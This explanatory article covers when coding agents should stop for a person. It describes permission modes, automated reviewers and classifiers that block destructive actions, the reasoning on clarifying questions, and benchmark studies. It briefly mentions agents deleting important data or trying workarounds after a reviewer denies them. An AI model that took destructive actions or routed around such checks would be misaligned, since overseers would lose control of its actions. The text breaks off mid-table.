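# Human-in-the-loop and fully autonomous coding agents: when interruption improves the outcome

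## How coding agents work and the ways they stop for a person

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks in many steps by reading and editing files, running commands and checking the results. Earlier programming assistants suggested the next line or function while a person typed, but an agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a bug, and may work on it for minutes or hours. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Amazon's Kiro all work this way. Agents came into wide use in 2025. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) counted 456,535 pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can review before they enter the main code, from five agents on the code-hosting site GitHub up to 22 June of that year. Codex, released about five weeks earlier, accounted for 411,621 of them.

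People use these agents in two broad ways. With a human in the loop, the agent pauses at some points for a person's answer, choice or approval. In an autonomous run, it works from start to finish without anyone's input. An agent that never asks may spend an hour building the wrong thing or delete something important, while one that asks about everything takes up the time it was supposed to save.

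### The cycle, on one small task

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to "add an export button to the orders page." The developer wants an Excel workbook, because the accounts department opens everything in Excel, but doesn't specify a file format. The task is underspecified, meaning the instructions lack information the agent needs to complete it correctly.

The agent first searches the project for the orders page, opens the relevant files and looks for an existing export function to copy. Then it plans to add a button, a function that turns the table's rows into a file, and a test. It now needs a file format, which neither the request nor the code specifies, so it picks CSV, a plain-text format with commas between the values, because that is the easiest to produce. It edits two files, writes the test and runs the project's test suite. One test fails on a badly formatted date. The agent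 reads the error, corrects the function and runs the tests again. They all pass, and the agent reports that the button is ready.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same cycle into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. A language model chooses each step. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, supplies the tools (file search, an editor, a terminal) and returns every result to the model, so the failed date test affects what the model does next.

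The check is the weak point in the export task because the agent based its test on its own assumption. The test passes if the button produces a well-formed CSV file, and repeating the cycle wouldn't help, since the word "Excel" appears nowhere in the project. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* uses a similar example, a like button, and gives two conditions for stopping: the model judges that it has finished, or it judges that it needs more context. Both depend on the model's judgement, so a run ends the same way whether the model's confident guess is right or wrong.

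### Five kinds of interruption

An interruption happens when the agent asks the person for input, or the person stops the agent, before the work is finished. This could happen at five points in the export task.

| Interruption | In the export task | What it asks of the person | Error it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | The agent asks "CSV or Excel?" | A fact about what they want | Work built on a wrong assumption |
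| Plan approval | The agent lists the files it will change and the format it will use, then waits | Reading and judging a proposed course of work | A poor approach, or a wrong assumption that the plan spells out |
| Permission prompt | The agent requests leave to install a spreadsheet library | A yes or no to one action | A harmful or unwanted action |
| Developer stops the agent | The developer sees "orders.csv" scroll past and presses a key | Watching the work | Further work in a visibly wrong direction |
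| Agent hands back | The library fails to install several times and the agent gives up | Finding the cause, then fixing it or changing course | Wasted attempts and risky workarounds |

Clarifying questions and permission prompts both appear as a box that needs a reply, but they guard against different problems. In the CSV version of the task, a developer could approve every command and still end up with a CSV file, and answering "Excel" would not protect them if the agent then installed a malicious package. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists Claude Code's tool for asking the user questions among the few things that no mode approves automatically, including the mode that otherwise lets everything run. Developers can therefore turn off nearly all permission prompts and still get the question about the format.

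Approving a plan requires more reading from the developer than answering a question. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files, so rejecting the plan wastes very little work. But the developer has to notice the problem, and the plan may not be detailed enough to reveal it. For example, a developer who wanted a different file format could catch the mistake in "write the rows to a CSV file" but not in "add export function".

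Permission prompts tend to arrive in bulk. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, describe how Kiro used to handle a request to fix one failing test: it paused before running the tests, again before editing the source file, and a third time before rerunning the tests. In a one-week sample of interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line version, it asked permission before 15.8% of tool calls, or about one in six. (A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as one command or one edit.)

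The developer can also interrupt without being asked, but only if they are present. In Claude Code, pressing Esc cancels whatever is running and makes the agent wait. Typing a correction lets the agent keep working, and it reads the message once the current tool calls finish. This is less disruptive and probably enough for a small change, such as asking for an Excel file instead.

Li and colleagues list the last kind of stop, handing tasks to human reviewers, among the four defining properties of an autonomous coding agent. Codex and Claude Code both set limits for one version of it, in which an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions in place of the user, keeps blocking the agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a denied agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. It may continue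 only by a materially safer route, and otherwise must stop and ask. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code goes back to asking the person to approve actions after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session. The CSV file would not trigger any of these limits, because nothing about it fails.

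### From constant approval to none

"Human in the loop" and "autonomous" are the two ends of a range, and most real work falls between them. Claude Code has six permission modes. Manual mode asks before most edits, shell commands and network access. The "accept edits" mode allows file changes but still asks about most commands. Auto mode passes the decisions to an automated reviewer, and bypass mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines, lets almost everything run. The other two modes don't fit on this range. They are plan mode and a mode for unattended scripts that denies anything that would need a prompt.

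Codex also sits in the middle of the range, but it uses a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach. The agent acts freely inside the sandbox and needs approval to go outside it. The user can have an automated reviewer decide whether to approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) shows that few decisions then reach a person. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer denied seven, and in three cases the agent stopped to ask the user. It would be odd to call this arrangement human in the loop, though a person did choose the sandbox's limits.

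People also review an agent's work after it finishes. According to Anthropic, the company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight, and its engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning. Nobody interrupts those runs, but a human still decides whether to merge the code. In the export task, a reviewer would open the pull request, see a CSV file and send it back. This catches the mistake only after the agent has built the wrong thing, so it leads to rework, which means undoing or replacing what rested on a wrong assumption.

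Late review also depends on being able to undo mistakes. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a developer can undo a bad edit. Anthropic warns that these snapshots don't cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. If the agent deletes customers' orders from a live database, reviewing the code later won't restore them.

Some teams are now reducing this final check as well. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), the team aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverts (changes that someone later has to withdraw). Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lets a project specify how many people must approve a change to each part of its code and where Claude may approve. GitHub has been more cautious. Its *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting that lets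 Copilot approve changes, but the setting is off by default, and Copilot's written assessment alone doesn't count towards the approvals that a change needs.

### Default settings in late 2026

Claude Code now starts many sessions in auto mode, which is close to fully autonomous. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in. Version 2.1.283 made it the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, although users and administrators can set another mode. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In Anthropic's tests it blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. When it blocks an action, the agent usually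 looks for a safer way or asks the user. Anthropic suggests manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Configuration files still use the value `default` for manual mode, although it is no longer the default in those sessions.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its Codex permissions guide, recommended "Ask for approval" as the starting choice for most tasks. In that mode, Codex edits files in the current workspace and runs routine local commands without asking, but stops for approval before it uses the internet or goes outside the workspace. In the desktop app, automatic review and full access appear in the menu only after users enable them in the settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends starting with read-only access in folders without version control, which have no history of changes to go back to.

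That guide, from June, uses the name "Auto" for a mode in which the agent edits freely in the workspace but needs human approval to go beyond it. So in Codex's "auto" mode a person answers the difficult requests, while in Claude Code's a model does. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reported the same Codex defaults in August. It also reported that a stricter policy named "untrusted", which had prompted before every command that changed anything, even inside the sandbox, ended on 20 August. Teams that want a stop before, say, every `git push` now have to write a rule for it. The sandbox was still central in November, when *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) described how Codex enforces file and network limits under the user's control.

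Kiro originally prompted users for approval often. Users could avoid the prompts by approving tools in advance or by trusting all tools, and 13.4% of sessions in the one-week sample began with all tools trusted. On 10 November 2026, Kiro added "Approve for me", an option that has a model review any action the user's own rules don't cover. The model allows routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe, and prompts the user when it is uncertain.

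### What counts as a better outcome

Whether an interruption improves the outcome depends on how the outcome is measured. Five measures matter here, including correctness, elapsed time, the developer's own time and rework. Correctness is whether the finished change does what the user wanted. The CSV button passes every test but is not correct in this sense. Elapsed time runs from the request to a usable result, including any wait for an answer. The developer's own time is the minutes spent answering, reading, reviewing and getting back into their previous work.

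Harm is damage beyond the task, such as lost data, leaked passwords or a broken service. An action's blast radius is how much harm it could do. In a study of real sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

These measures often move in different directions. If the agent asks a question at six in the evening and the developer answers at nine the next morning, the task takes fifteen hours longer but uses perhaps ten seconds of the developer's time. Speed and correctness can diverge too. Li and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot finished half of its pull requests within 13 minutes, but projects accepted Copilot's pull requests less often than those from human developers.

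Experiments usually measure correctness with tests. The resolve rate is the share of software issues for which the agent's change passes the tests. The best-known collection, SWE-bench, contains real issues from Python projects on GitHub. As in the export button example, a change can pass the tests without satisfying the person who asked for it.

Pass@3 is the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time on a single try would score 78% on pass@3. This score somewhat overstates the agent's usefulness, since a developer with three versions still has to work out which one is right. Attempts at an underspecified task are also rarely independent. An agent that chooses CSV every time will fail the export task all three times,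 because extra attempts don't supply the missing fact.

To study the questions agents ask without recruiting hundreds of developers, researchers often use a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent in place of a person. The experimenter removes a detail from the task, gives the simulated user the full version, and lets the agent ask for what is missing. The method is cheap and easy to repeat. But a simulated user replies at once and has no other work to return to, so these experiments can measure how much an answer helps the agent, but not how long a person would take to give it or how much the interruption would disrupt their work.

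## When a question is worth the interruption

A clarifying question takes a few minutes of someone's time now and may prevent a larger loss later. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *q* the chance that an answer would put a wrong guess right, *L* the loss if the guess stays wrong, and *c* the full cost of asking. The agent should ask when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

To see why, compare the average result of each choice. An agent that goes ahead loses *L* whenever its guess is wrong, which comes to *pL* on average. An agent that asks costs the developer *c* every time, and some wrong guesses survive the answer, which adds an average loss of *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Asking therefore removes *pL* − *p*(1 − *q*)*L* = *pqL* of expected loss, and it pays when that is more than *c*. (This assumes that an answer never turns a right guess into a wrong one.)

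The term *c* covers the time spent noticing the question, working out the answer and getting back into other work, plus any delay to the task. The chance *q* is below 1 because the developer may not know the answer, or the agent may ask about the wrong detail. *L* and *c* are both measured in minutes of the developer's time so that they can be compared. If an agent rebuilds a feature overnight, the developer loses only the time spent finding the mistake, explaining it and reviewing the new version.

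The figures in this table are illustrative, with *q* = 0.9 and *c* = 5 minutes.

| Open point | *p* | *L* | Average saving (*pqL*) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export format, with nothing in the project to go on | 0.30 | 40 minutes | 10.8 minutes | Ask |
| Export format, where every existing export is CSV | 0.05 | 40 minutes | 1.8 minutes | Proceed |
| Whether stored prices include tax, with other features about to build on the answer | 0.05 | 960 minutes (two working days) | 43.2 minutes | Ask |

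Setting *pqL* equal to *c* gives the break-even chance of error, *p* = *c*/(*qL*). For the 40-minute loss it is 5/36, or 13.9%, so the agent should ask if its chance of being wrong is more than about one in seven. For the two-day loss it is 5/864, or about 0.6%. An agent that is 95% sure should therefore go ahead with the file format but ask about the tax. A fixed rule such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" would get the tax case wrong, because its threshold doesn't depend on *L*.

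### Howard's clairvoyant and Horvitz's calendar

The product *pqL* is a simple case of the value of information, the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. Ronald Howard showed how to calculate this value in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, which appears in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He wanted to account for consequences as well as probability, because Claude Shannon's theory of communication measured information by probability alone. In Shannon's theory, news that you have lost all your money counts the same as news that you are having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally likely.

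Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. It doesn't know its own cost, which could be anything from $0 to $1 million, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from $0 to $2 million. Its best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant offering to reveal one of the unknowns. Learning its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by about $10,000. Learning the rival bid would raise it by about $281,000, or 27 times as much, although the range of uncertainty is only twice as wide. The rival bid is worth more to know because the company can then decide whether to win the contract.

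A clairvoyant is always right, so the value of clairvoyance is an upper limit on the value of any real, fallible source. In the rule for coding agents, a perfect answer has *q* = 1 and is worth *pL*. In the second row of the table, *pL* is two minutes, so no wording could make the question worth five minutes.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this kind of reasoning to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test system, LookOut, read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or go ahead and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of acting is

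*P* × (utility of acting when wanted) + (1 − *P*) × (utility of acting when unwanted)

where *P* is the probability that the user wants the service. The other two options have formulas of the same form. Plotted against *P*, each is a straight line, and the best option is whichever line is highest. Doing nothing usually wins at low probabilities, asking in the middle and acting at the top, so two thresholds are enough to run the system. They also move with circumstances. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted appointment window does more harm, and LookOut needs to be surer before opening one.

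A coding agent with a task can rarely do nothing, so the rule above corresponds to Horvitz's upper threshold, between asking and acting. He also recommended that a system do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. The agent adding an export button could likewise build the button and collect the rows, then leave the file writer until it knows the format.

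*Act or Clarify?* (2026) similarly proposes that people in conversation ask clarifying questions when their best available action could turn out much worse than what they would do if fully informed.

### Having the model do the calculation

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate these quantities while talking to a user. Their formula for the net value of a question is

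NetVoI = *V*(after the answer) − *V*(now) − *c*

*V*(now) is the expected utility of the best action given what the agent currently believes. To calculate it, the model lists the things the user might want and gives each a probability. It then drafts closed questions, predicts how likely each answer is, and re-estimates the probabilities given each answer. *V*(after the answer) is the expected utility of the best action once the user has answered, averaged over the possible answers. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is above zero.

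In the export task, suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to CSV and 30% to Excel. If the agent acts now, it will choose CSV, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes. A fully reliable answer removes that loss, so the question is worth 12 minutes before accounting for the interruption, or 10.8 minutes if *q* is 0.9. A question about the button's colour is worth zero if the agent would copy the page's existing style whatever the reply, even though the answer might remove just as much uncertainty.

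Dong and colleagues tested the method in four domains outside coding: guessing an animal from yes-or-no answers, diagnosing a patient, recommending a flight, and shopping online from requests with details removed. They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a set level. They tuned the fixed number and the confidence level for each setting, while their method needed no tuning. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

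One pair of games shows why the stakes matter. A correct animal guess earned 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and each question deducted 0.05. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, at 55% confidence, and guessed correctly. Asking until 90% confident would have taken 17 questions to reach the same answer. In the diagnosis game, following the 90% rule would have meant stopping after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent asked 13 questions and changed its diagnosis.

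The largest reported gain came from Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and medical games, with the same penalty of 0.05 per question. The method scored 5.01 utility points, 1.36 more than the 3.65 for always asking five questions. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 0.90 points below the best tuned confidence level, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, worse than never asking. An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't, on average, do worse than one that never asks, because it asks only when it expects a net gain. Most likely, the model overestimated the value of the answers.

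These games also differ from programming because the agent chose among 100 animals or 15 diseases, whereas a coding agent has no list of everything a developer might have meant. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks and which questions users can answer, which amounts to measuring *L* and *q*. It then uses the results to train models to ask questions.

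### Scoring a question by the decision it changes

Dong and colleagues' method has the model estimate the value of its own questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) computes that value exactly in Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and an operator, played by a person or a language model, holds the missing facts. Each task is an optimisation problem, so solver software can find the best plan with or without any given fact.

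The solver first gives every plan a loss: 0 if it is the best possible, 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best. The worth of a missing fact *h* is then its minimax regret:

regret(*h*) = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if *h* is false, loss if *h* is true)

This is the loss the agent risks even with the safest plan when it doesn't know *h*. If a single plan is best either way, the regret is zero and there is no reason to ask. Unlike *pqL*, this measure doesn't include probability, so it measures how much could go wrong but not how likely that is.

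In a candy-blending task, an updated price for glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but has zero regret. The best recipe stays the same, so asking about the price gains nothing. An updated price for maltose changes the best recipe and has a regret of 0.093. Tang and colleagues also planted "twins", facts that sound just like an important one but have no effect on the best plan. In a ride-planning task, for example, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affects the best plan, but its twin, vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline, does not.

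Four models were tested with a simulated operator whose habits were copied from 79 sessions with 19 people. Loss here is measured on the first plan, before any feedback.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss when it has to ask | Loss when told everything | Important facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
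| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

The models could mostly solve the problems once they had the facts. Without those facts, between 58% and 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all of them. Asking more questions didn't fix this. On the main set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins, so it did no better than an agent picking topics at random.

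The benchmark's operator answers only questions about a specific object, so "any other constraints?" gets no useful reply. A cooperative developer would probably answer that question, so a coding agent might do better in practice. But the agent would still have difficulty telling an important gap from a trivial one. Planning tasks are also at least closer to programming than guessing animals is.

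### When the estimates are wrong

The agent has to estimate *p* itself, and models do this unevenly. Dong and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort rose. The paper's own system, REVOIR, explicitly compares the value of asking with that of acting. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

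A poor estimate of *p* does harm only if it falls on the wrong side of the break-even point. Suppose the true chance of error is 30% but the agent puts it at 2%. If an error would waste 40 minutes, the agent goes ahead without asking, because it expects a question to save only 0.7 minutes when the real figure is 10.8. If an error would waste two days, it still asks, since even 2% is well above the 0.6% break-even point. An overconfident agent is therefore most likely to skip questions about moderate losses, which may well be the most common kind.

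*L* is often unknown until later. A wrong export format wastes 40 minutes if a reviewer spots it that afternoon, but far more if the accounts department has built its month-end process on the file. The agent should therefore use the average loss, not the typical one. If there is a 90% chance of losing 40 minutes and a 10% chance of losing 960, the average is 132 minutes. At *p* = 0.05 a question then saves 5.9 minutes and is just worth asking, although an agent using the typical loss would have proceeded without asking. Developers usually know more than the agent about what depends on a piece of code, so a team could list the kinds of change that always need a question, much as Horvitz let LookOut's users set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves.

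One answer can also change how much the agent needs another. In Ask2Decide's ride-planning task, the regret for vehicle 1's return time is 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records and 0.007 for one that knows all the other facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides, it rises from zero to 0.141. In Howard's bidding example, knowing both unknowns is worth 29/96 of a unit, slightly more than the 28/96 they are worth separately (1/96 and 27/96). If two answers are useful only together, any method that scores questions one at a time, as Dong and colleagues' does, gives each question a score of zero, and the agent asks neither.

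The cost *c* isn't fixed either, especially when one person supervises several agents. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) describe two coding agents that stop at the same moment, one to ask which time zone defines a business day for a sales report and the other whether a coupon and a loyalty discount can be combined. Answering either question first delays the other task. The researchers count the notification, the answering time and the delay as separate costs, and prove that no policy treating each task in isolation is optimal. In their simulations, a policy that estimated how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

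Their model also includes an option that the simple rule leaves out, which is to look for the answer. The time zone may be in the project's tests or issue history. Each failed search makes the next less promising. For example, if there is a 60% chance that the answer is on record and each search has a 50% chance of finding it when it is, the first search succeeds 30% of the time, the second 21% and the third 14%. At some point asking becomes cheaper. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because it can carry on while it waits. (How quickly answers lose value during a task, and how much developers' interruptions cost, are matters for measurement.)

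### Cheap review and undo

Making a mistake easier to catch and reverse lowers *L*, and so reduces the need to ask. Suppose the developer looks at the exported file as soon as it is ready, sees that it is CSV, and types "Excel, please". If this takes six minutes in all, a question at *p* = 0.3 saves only 1.6 minutes on average. The question itself takes five minutes, so the agent should build the button without asking. At the same *p*, a five-minute question breaks even when *L* is 5/0.27, or about 18.5 minutes.

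Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this into REVOIR by counting the user's correction as information the agent gains from acting. When users could easily correct answers in a question-answering task, the system often calculated that asking first had no advantage. But language models simulated the users, and models correct mistakes more helpfully than people do. Tang and colleagues found that after a wrong plan, human operators left out the correcting fact in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. If a developer writes only "this isn't right", the agent has to guess again, and a six-minute fix becomes two or three rounds of review.

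Quick repairs don't reduce the rare, large losses, some of which nobody can undo. In the example with an average loss of 132 minutes, the rare two-day losses account for 96 of those minutes. Cutting the ordinary repair from 40 minutes to six brings the average down to 101 minutes, while halving the chance of a two-day loss brings it down to 86.

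## What wrong guesses cost when instructions are incomplete

In the rule *pqL* > *c*, *pq* is the share of runs in which an answer turns a failure into a success. Researchers can estimate it by removing details from a task and subtracting the agent's success rate when it has to guess from its success rate when it can ask.

### The same 500 issues, with and without the details

The main experiment on coding comes from Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues that human reviewers judged complete enough to solve. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out whatever an agent would need to fix it. Six models then worked in three settings:

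- **Full:** the agent had the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and couldn't ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent had only the summary and couldn't ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent had the summary and questioned a simulated user, also GPT-4o, which held the full issue, the discussion and a list of the files to change.

Every model resolved significantly more issues in the interaction setting than in the hidden one, and significantly fewer than with the full issue.

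| Model | Resolve rate with questions | Share of its full-issue rate | Full-issue rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.6% | 89% | about 69% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 54.9% | not given | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.6% | up to 80% | about 50% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 26.8% | up to 80% | about 34% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7.2% | 59% | about 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 54% | about 9% |

The resolve rates for Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 3 Coder, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama are weighted averages of the paper's separate figures for runs with and without a question about file locations. The paper also gives lower rates for Claude Sonnet 4 (41.8%) and Qwen 3 Coder (46%) that don't match those figures.

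The paper's best-known number, a gain of "up to 74%", is relative. A model that rose from 23% to 40% would have gained 74%, but only 17 percentage points. *Asking What Matters*, a follow-up that shares two of the authors, reports results for a single agent on 250 shortened issues. The agent resolved 22.4% without questions, 36.8% when a specially trained model asked questions first, and 41.6% with the full issue. Asking therefore added 14.4 points, a relative gain of 64%. It brought the agent to 88% of its full-issue rate but recovered only 75% of the successes lost to missing details. Claude Sonnet 4's 89% likewise doesn't mean that questions recovered 89% of the lost successes.

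Those 14.4 points are an estimate of *pq* for very badly described tasks. If the developer needs five minutes to answer all the questions, asking saves time on average once a failed run wastes more than about 35 minutes (5/0.144).

Asking didn't make the agents more efficient. Claude Sonnet 4's average run grew from 65 steps to 75 when it could ask, and Qwen 3 Coder took about 65 either way. Qwen sometimes got a file's location from the user and then searched the code for it anyway.

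King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, found the opposite on the same 500 issues. Their simulated user opened with a brief request, and every agent had a tool for messaging the user. Averaged across four models, a standard agent, which rarely sought information, resolved 32.9% of issues in 61.0 steps at $0.48 per task. The question-asking agent from *Ambig-SWE* resolved 44.1% in 50.1 steps at $0.40 per task. The resolve rate rose from 47.5% to 54.6% with GPT-5, and from 34.3% to 54.2% with the smaller GPT-5-mini. So an answer can save work, but probably only if the model stops searching for the information it has just received.

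### Telling complete instructions from incomplete ones

In the interaction setting, Vijayvargiya and colleagues told agents in the prompt that the user had hidden details and that they should ask for them. They also tested whether agents would notice missing details without being told. They gave each agent either a full issue or a shortened one, and allowed it to ask questions in both cases. They told agents to ask if anything was unclear (neutral), to check carefully before starting (moderate), or that their success depended on having all the details (strong). An agent that always asks or never asks scores 50% on this test.

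| Model | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, moderate | Accuracy, strong | Shortened issues with no question (strong) | Full issues with a needless question (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% | 6% | 93% |
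| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Only the two Sonnet models exceeded 80% under any instruction. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, while Llama asked about almost everything when pressed. Under the neutral instruction, even Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the shortened issues. The test was easy, because a two-line summary looks nothing like a full bug report. One missing file format in an otherwise detailed request would be much harder to spot. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so models got no credit for asking later.

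### Asking what the user wants and asking where the files are

Vijayvargiya and colleagues sorted the answers into two types. Informational answers describe the expected behaviour or the error, and agents got some in nearly every run. Navigational answers name the files to change, which an agent could also find by searching the project.

| Model | Runs in which it learned file locations | Resolve rate without them | Resolve rate with them |
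|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 19% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | 37.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25% | 24.8% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30% | 4.3% | 6.3% |

The models chose when to ask for file locations, so the two groups of issues may differ in other ways. Still, the gap between them is 22 points for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and only six for its successor, which is better at finding files by itself. A developer using a current agent has little reason to answer questions about file locations. The Sonnet models mostly avoided asking them by exploring the code first and asking only about what they couldn't learn from it. Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0 questions per issue this way and learned nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder, which asked 6.0.

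Questions can also be useless because the user doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per issue and the trained model asked 3.0, with about the same success. Error messages and other signs of the failure were the subject of 26% of the trained model's questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. These details were most strongly associated with success, although the estimates for different kinds of information overlap. When the researchers trained a version without the reward for answerable questions, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%, only slightly above the 22.4% without questions.

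### Real issues and newer models

*Ambig-SWE* made its issues artificially vague by replacing them with summaries that kept about 18% of the original wording on average. Real incomplete issues contain more code snippets and error messages, which give an agent more information, so the experiment probably overstates how much a typical question helps. The models are also old, and some may have been trained on these public issues. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted only 100 of the 500 issues in the hidden setting because of the expense.

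In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 163 real requests, which they didn't shorten to create artificial gaps. They compared each request with the change that developers merged, and found an average of 4.5 requirements per task that the request had left implicit. In one request, someone reported that importing tab-separated files removed spaces it should have kept, but didn't mention that the import of comma-separated files had to stay as it was. Three coding agents, each paired with six models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, resolved 31.5% of tasks on average. In most pairings, missed requirements were the largest cause of failure, accounting for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs. A language model assigned the causes, and its labels matched human judgments in 46 of 50 checked cases. The agents had nobody to ask, and they could have worked out some of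 the missed requirements from the code, so the study doesn't show how many failures a question would have prevented.

The simulated user, which answers immediately, is harder to replace, and the choice of model to play it can change which coding agent scores higher. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), GPT 5.5 resolved more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 when Opus 4.7 played the user (25.3% vs. 22.7%), but fewer when GPT 5.5 played the user (24.0% vs. 30.7%).

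### Critical, divergent and benign gaps

Some missing details don't matter. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sorted gaps by their effect on agents' work. A language model marked the pieces of information in a complete task, and the researchers deleted one or two of them. They ran an agent on the result several times and recorded each run's final state, meaning which of the task's checkpoints it had passed. With *c* successful runs and *k* different final states, they defined three kinds of gap:

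| Kind of gap | Definition | What happens | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | *c* = 0 | Every run fails | 121 |
| Divergent | *c* > 0 and *k* > 1 | Some runs succeed and the results vary | 94 |
| Benign | *c* > 0 and *k* = 1 | Every run reaches the same successful result | 70 |

The 285 variants come from three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro (harder coding issues), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work at a software firm), and MCP-Atlas (use of outside tools). These are the pass@3 scores on the 100 coding variants, first without a user to ask and then with one.

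| Model | Outcome-critical (31) | Divergent (34) | Benign (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
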